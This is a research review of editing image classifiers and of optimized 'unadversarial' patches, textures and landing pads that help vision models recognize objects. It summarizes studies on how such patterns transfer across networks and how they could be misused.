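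Language-model agents can now make edits too. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave agents tools to inspect and change a classifier's weights without gradient descent. Each edit's score was the share of target pictures it corrected minus the share of other pictures it disturbed. On normally trained classifiers, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.63 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. When the researchers simulated edits while training the classifiers, the averages rose to 0.74 and 0.72. Nobody had given the agents the rank-one formula, yet Opus's changes to the final layer were almost exactly rank one. But overall accuracy ended 3 to 4 points below that of the unedited classifier, a much larger drop than the 0.25% that Santurkar and colleagues allowed in their synthetic tests.

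Agents may be more useful for finding a fault than for making the change. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults such as reversed color channels or flipped filters in vision models. Of 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, a script written with knowledge of the fault types repaired 30 and the agent repaired 33. On five fault types the script did not cover, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired four. The agent also left all 21 healthy models alone. These faults have a known correct answer, unlike a classifier's reliance on roads, so the agent's success may not extend to spurious features.

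Brown and colleagues point out that the key-value idea also spread to language models. ROME, the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, uses a key for the subject of a fact, such as a landmark, and changes the value so that the model gives a different location. Its successor MEMIT, from Kevin Meng, David Bau and others, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) challenges the apparent success of such methods. In one of the paper's tests, MEMIT scored 98.0% for efficacy but also 95.7% for hallucination, where a lower score is better.

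### Confining and combining edits

The MIT group asked in *Editing a Classifier* how to confine an edit to one context. The reference pictures in COAR-Edit are a partial answer, since a developer could include skis on snow among the pictures whose predictions should stay the same. But that protects only pictures similar to the references, and Ropinski and Kranz's agents lost overall accuracy despite having 64 reference pictures for each edit. Blending weights doesn't confine an edit either, because it weakens the edit everywhere, and the layer still treats snow the same way around a car as around a pair of skis.

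The group's other question was how to edit several rules at once. COAR-Edit and *Dyslexify* handle many misleading words with one change, but they weaken the model's response to writing in general to do it. MEMIT makes many separate changes to facts in a language model. For image classifiers, *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* leaves simultaneous edits to future work, and Ropinski and Kranz do the same for a series of edits to one network. A developer who wanted to correct how a classifier handles snow, wooden wheels and the word "iPod" would have little evidence on whether the three edits interfere with one another.

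## Can objects be designed so that models recognize them more reliably?

To design objects that a classifier recognizes more reliably, Salman and colleagues use the same formula as an attacker but minimize the loss instead of maximizing it:

δ_unadv = arg min over δ ∈ Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

A designer controls the object but not the rest of the picture. A drone company, for example, controls its landing pad but not the fog, the camera or the surrounding roofs. The set of permitted changes, Δ, therefore covers only the object's surface, and one pattern has to work in every picture. The task would be trivial if the designer controlled every pixel, because they could write the answer into the picture. Salman and colleagues tried flat patches that stick onto an object and textures that cover a three-dimensional object.

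### How the search works

Each class gets its own patch. The procedure for "tiger" is as follows.

1. Fill a small square with random pixels.
2. Take a batch of training pictures of tigers.
3. Rotate, scale and shift the square at random, and paste it over each picture.
4. Run the pictures through the classifier and calculate the loss for the label "tiger".
5. Calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and move each one a small step in the direction that lowers it.
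6. Repeat from step 2 with new pictures and new positions.

The random placement stops the patch from depending on one angle or background. Salman and colleagues went through the training pictures 30 times, although the patches settled within the first ten.

Designing a texture requires a 3D computer model of the object and a set of background pictures. In each round, a rendering program draws the object in a random position with the current texture, and the algorithm lays the drawing over a random background. The classifier's gradient shows how each pixel of the finished picture should change. An ordinary rendering program provides no gradient for turning these into changes to the texture, so the algorithm uses a map of which texture point appears at each pixel. If a pixel shows point (40, 75) of the texture, the algorithm applies that pixel's gradient to that point. The result is approximate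 because the method ignores lighting and distortion.

### Why a small patch can have a large effect

Suppose a classifier calculates the score for a class by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. A square patch 50 pixels wide has 2,500 pixels, about 5% of a 224-by-224 picture. If each of these pixels has a weight of 0.004 or −0.004 for the correct class, changing one from mid-gray to white or black changes the score by only 0.002. But the search can change all of them, each in whichever direction raises the score, which adds 2,500 × 0.002 = 5.

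Suppose a clear photograph of a jet scores 6 for "warplane" and 3 for the nearest rival. Fog hides much of the jet and lowers the "warplane" score to 1, so the classifier picks the rival. At full contrast, the patch would add 5 and bring the score back to 6. Even if fog halves the patch's contrast, the patch still adds 2.5, and "warplane" wins by 3.5 to 3. Real classifiers are not linear, but they too can respond strongly to many small changes that all push a score in the same direction.

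### Results on standard pictures

Salman and colleagues pasted patches onto ImageNet validation pictures at random positions, scales and angles, using four patch sizes that covered 1 to 45% of the picture. In their preprint of December 2020, a patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 26.3 points on clean pictures and by an average of 31.7 points across the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. Larger patches helped more. The researchers used no damaged pictures when searching for the patch designs, and they damaged the test pictures after adding the patches, so the damage affected the patches too. The results support their claim that a designer does not have to predict what will go wrong.

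They compared the patches with three simpler ideas:

- **QR codes.** They gave each class its own QR code and used standard software to read it. This did much worse than the patches under the same damage.
- **A good training picture.** For each class, they pasted in the training picture with the lowest loss, to check whether optimization added anything to a clear example of the class. The lowest-loss picture worked better than a random training picture.
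- **Fixed noise.** They assigned each class a random pattern and trained a new classifier on pictures that contained these patterns. It did worse than the original classifier with optimized patches on every kind of damage, even though its training had included the patterns.

The preprint is inconsistent about which network the main test used. The text names a ResNet-50, but the caption to the detailed ImageNet results names the smaller ResNet-18. If the gain is in percentage points, ResNet-18 is more likely, because an ordinary ResNet-50 already gets about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures right and has no room to gain 26.3 points. The networks in the various experiments were:

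| Design | Optimized on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet patches | ResNet-50 or ResNet-18 | the same network |
| CIFAR-10 patches | ResNet-50 | the same network |
| Vehicle textures | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Landing pad | ResNet-18, retrained to estimate position | the same network |
| Printed patches | the network used for the ImageNet patches | ResNet-18 |

Only the vehicle textures clearly had to work on a network other than the one that shaped them.

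### Vehicles, landing pads and printed patches

For the vehicle test, Salman and colleagues made textures for a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck. They placed the vehicles in a simulated city in AirSim, Microsoft's simulator for drones and cars, and photographed each from 1,000 camera positions at each of five locations. The textures generally raised accuracy in clear air, fog and dust. The container ship was the exception. According to their blog post, the classifier did slightly better on the ordinary ship in light fog and dust, and the new texture helped only as conditions got worse. The researchers also tried a plain light-colored warplane, in case the original was too dark to see, but the classifier did worse on it than on the original.

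In the drone test, a network estimated the landing pad's position from a downward-facing camera, and a controller used the estimate to steer. In clear air, the drone landed correctly every time on both the standard pad and the optimized one. In fog, it landed correctly 100% of the time on the optimized pad and 60% on the standard one. In thicker fog, it landed correctly more than 70% of the time on the optimized pad and never on the standard one.

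Finally, the researchers printed four patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to objects and photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without its patch.

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

Over all 72 pairs of photographs, the number of correct answers rose from 27 to 48. The sample is small, but every object improved, and the patches had to work under real lighting and despite imperfect printing. The blog post gives different figures, with accuracy rising from 67% to 78% for the plane and from 46% to 96% for the car. A score of 46% is not possible out of 18, so the car figures must come from a different set of photographs.

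### Does the patch help the model recognize the object?

The classifier could have achieved the benchmark gains by recognizing the patches alone, without identifying the objects. The researchers chose each patch according to the picture's true label, so every tiger got the tiger patch. They also allowed the patch to appear anywhere in the picture, including on the background, because most classification datasets do not record where the object is.

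Earlier research on attacks shows that this can happen. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used almost the same search to make patches that cause a classifier to predict a chosen wrong class. VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed "toaster" sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, though there was no toaster in the scene. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was far less effective. They suggest that a classifier learns to pick out the most prominent item because it must give one label to a picture that may contain several. An optimized patch can be more prominent to the classifier than any real object.

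The two searches differ in that the "toaster" patch had to overcome whatever was in a random picture, while Salman and colleagues optimized each patch only on pictures of its own class. Their patches could therefore work by adding to the evidence from the object, but the objective doesn't favor such patches over ones that work by themselves.

Later work suggests that patches help more when a classifier can recognize them without the object. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, designed frames to go around objects such as traffic signs. Their method first optimizes an empty frame until a classifier assigns it to the right class. In one test, adding this step raised accuracy on damaged pictures from 61.73% to 71.21%.

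One could test how Salman and colleagues' patches work by pasting the tiger patch onto empty lawns and pictures of other animals, and counting how often the classifier predicts "tiger". If it does so as often without a tiger as with one, the patch is acting as a label. If it does so only when a tiger is present, the patch is making the tiger easier to recognize.

The objection does not apply to the drone test, because the landing pad looks the same in every flight while the correct answer, the pad's position relative to the drone, keeps changing. The pattern on the pad cannot encode that answer, so it must make the position easier to measure. The drone test is therefore better evidence for the method than the larger ImageNet experiment, although it covers only one simulated task.

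A patch that acts as a label could still be useful, but it would compete with fiducial markers, which are fixed patterns placed in a scene as reference points. Robots often use AprilTags, which look like coarse QR codes. Salman and colleagues point out that markers need software written to detect them, whereas their patterns work with an existing network. The network can also recognize the object when the pattern is out of view. They add that AprilTags lose accuracy at steep angles and work only at short range. AprilTags are made for this kind of job, so a pad marked with them would have been a more demanding comparison than QR codes.

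### Do the designs work on other models?

A carmaker that paints its cars for easy recognition needs the pattern to work on other companies' vision systems. Pestana, Liu and colleagues proposed this use in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (2021), for a method they developed at about the same time as Madry Lab's. Their "assistive signals" are also patches and textures that lower the loss, but the researchers used a rendering program that supplies gradients, so the search could account for lighting and camera angle.

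Pestana and colleagues tested patches on five 3D objects, each from three views. The classifier got seven of the 15 views right without a patch, seven with patches optimized on flat photographs, and all 15 with patches optimized in 3D. They argue that flat optimization transfers poorly to the real world, but Salman and colleagues' printed patches did help, even though they were optimized on flat images.

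Textures optimized for one network did not reliably help others. Pestana and colleagues optimized textures for one car on each of four networks, then tested them on the other three. With textures covering the whole car, the networks classified it correctly in 17 of 36 cases, compared with six for the plain car. When the researchers left the windows, lights and tires uncovered and optimized the rest strongly, the number fell to three. The full textures contained details that people can recognize, such as a door handle that the original car lacked, while the partial ones looked more like noise. This suggests that patterns transfer better when they contain visible features of the object, though the test used only one car.

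Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem when they used Salman and colleagues' code to make patches for CIFAR-10. Patches optimized on VGG-16 raised its accuracy on damaged pictures from 54.67% to 94.93% but lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 51.51% to 37.15%. When they tested each of four networks with patches from the other three, accuracy fell on both clean and damaged pictures in all 12 cases, by 7 to 37 points on the clean ones. The vehicle textures may have avoided this drop because ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 are closely related designs and the textures covered the whole object.

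Wang and colleagues' own patches, when optimized on a single network, also lowered other networks' accuracy on undamaged pictures. So the researchers optimized each patch on all four networks together and pushed it toward patterns that the networks responded to in common. These patches raised accuracy on damaged pictures to between 76% and 91%, from about 50 to 55% without a patch.

Wang and colleagues also printed patches for three real traffic signs and photographed the signs in ordinary, snowy and bright conditions, and with an adversarial patch attached. The classifier got 51 of 108 photographs right with no added pattern, 46 with unadversarial patches and 75 with the new frames. The five-photograph difference is too small to show that unadversarial patches did harm, but they did not help here. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so an independent comparison would be more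 convincing.

Optimizing on several models also worked for object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. In *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*, Si, Li and colleagues (2023) imagined pedestrians wearing a patch on a raincoat so that self-driving cars would notice them in fog. They put a patch at the center of each object, covering at most a quarter of its box. Patches optimized on one detector helped another with only some kinds of object. When the researchers alternated between two detectors while optimizing the patches, the patches also improved the results of three other detectors.

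Si and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know the conditions in advance. On pictures with simulated frost, patches from a search without frost raised one detector's average precision, a score for both naming and locating objects, from 14.3 to 17.8. Including frost in the search raised it from 14.0 to 22.0. Patches can therefore help even when the designer hasn't planned for the weather, but planning for it roughly doubled the benefit in this test. In filmed tests with printed patches and added frost, accuracy improved by an average of 30%.

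These results all come from convolutional networks, so they are weak evidence about vision transformers.

### Access and misuse

The search uses gradients, so a designer must have the network's weights or a close substitute. The transfer results show that a pattern made with a poor substitute can make the object harder to recognize. For the same reason, a company that replaces its drones' vision network may have to repaint its landing pads.

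If a "stop sign" patch makes a network report a stop sign whatever it is stuck to, someone could create a hazard by putting a copy on a van. Pestana and colleagues tried to prevent such misuse by optimizing each patch only on pictures of its own class, but this does not penalize a patch for changing the network's answer on other pictures. A safer search would also paste the patch onto other objects and require the network to keep naming them correctly. Detectors may limit this problem because they can report several objects at once. Brown, Mané and colleagues expected a "toaster" patch to make a detector report a toaster at that spot without affecting the rest of the picture. Si and colleagues found no average loss in performance on other objects in the scene, but they call for more realistic tests of whether patches make unpatched pedestrians harder to detect.

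Helpful patterns can also make a bad model look accurate. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) raised an untrained network's accuracy from 8.56% to 99.56% by making tiny changes across whole CIFAR-10 pictures. They call such inputs "hypocritical examples" and warn that someone could alter the signs on a test route so that an unsafe car passes. Anyone who tests a vision system on optimized objects should therefore test it on ordinary ones too.

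Defenses against harmful patches could also affect helpful ones. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) trains YOLOv10, a fast object detector, on pictures of people with adversarial patches pasted onto them. A detector that learns to ignore such patches might also respond less to a helpful patch on a pedestrian, since the same kind of search produces both.
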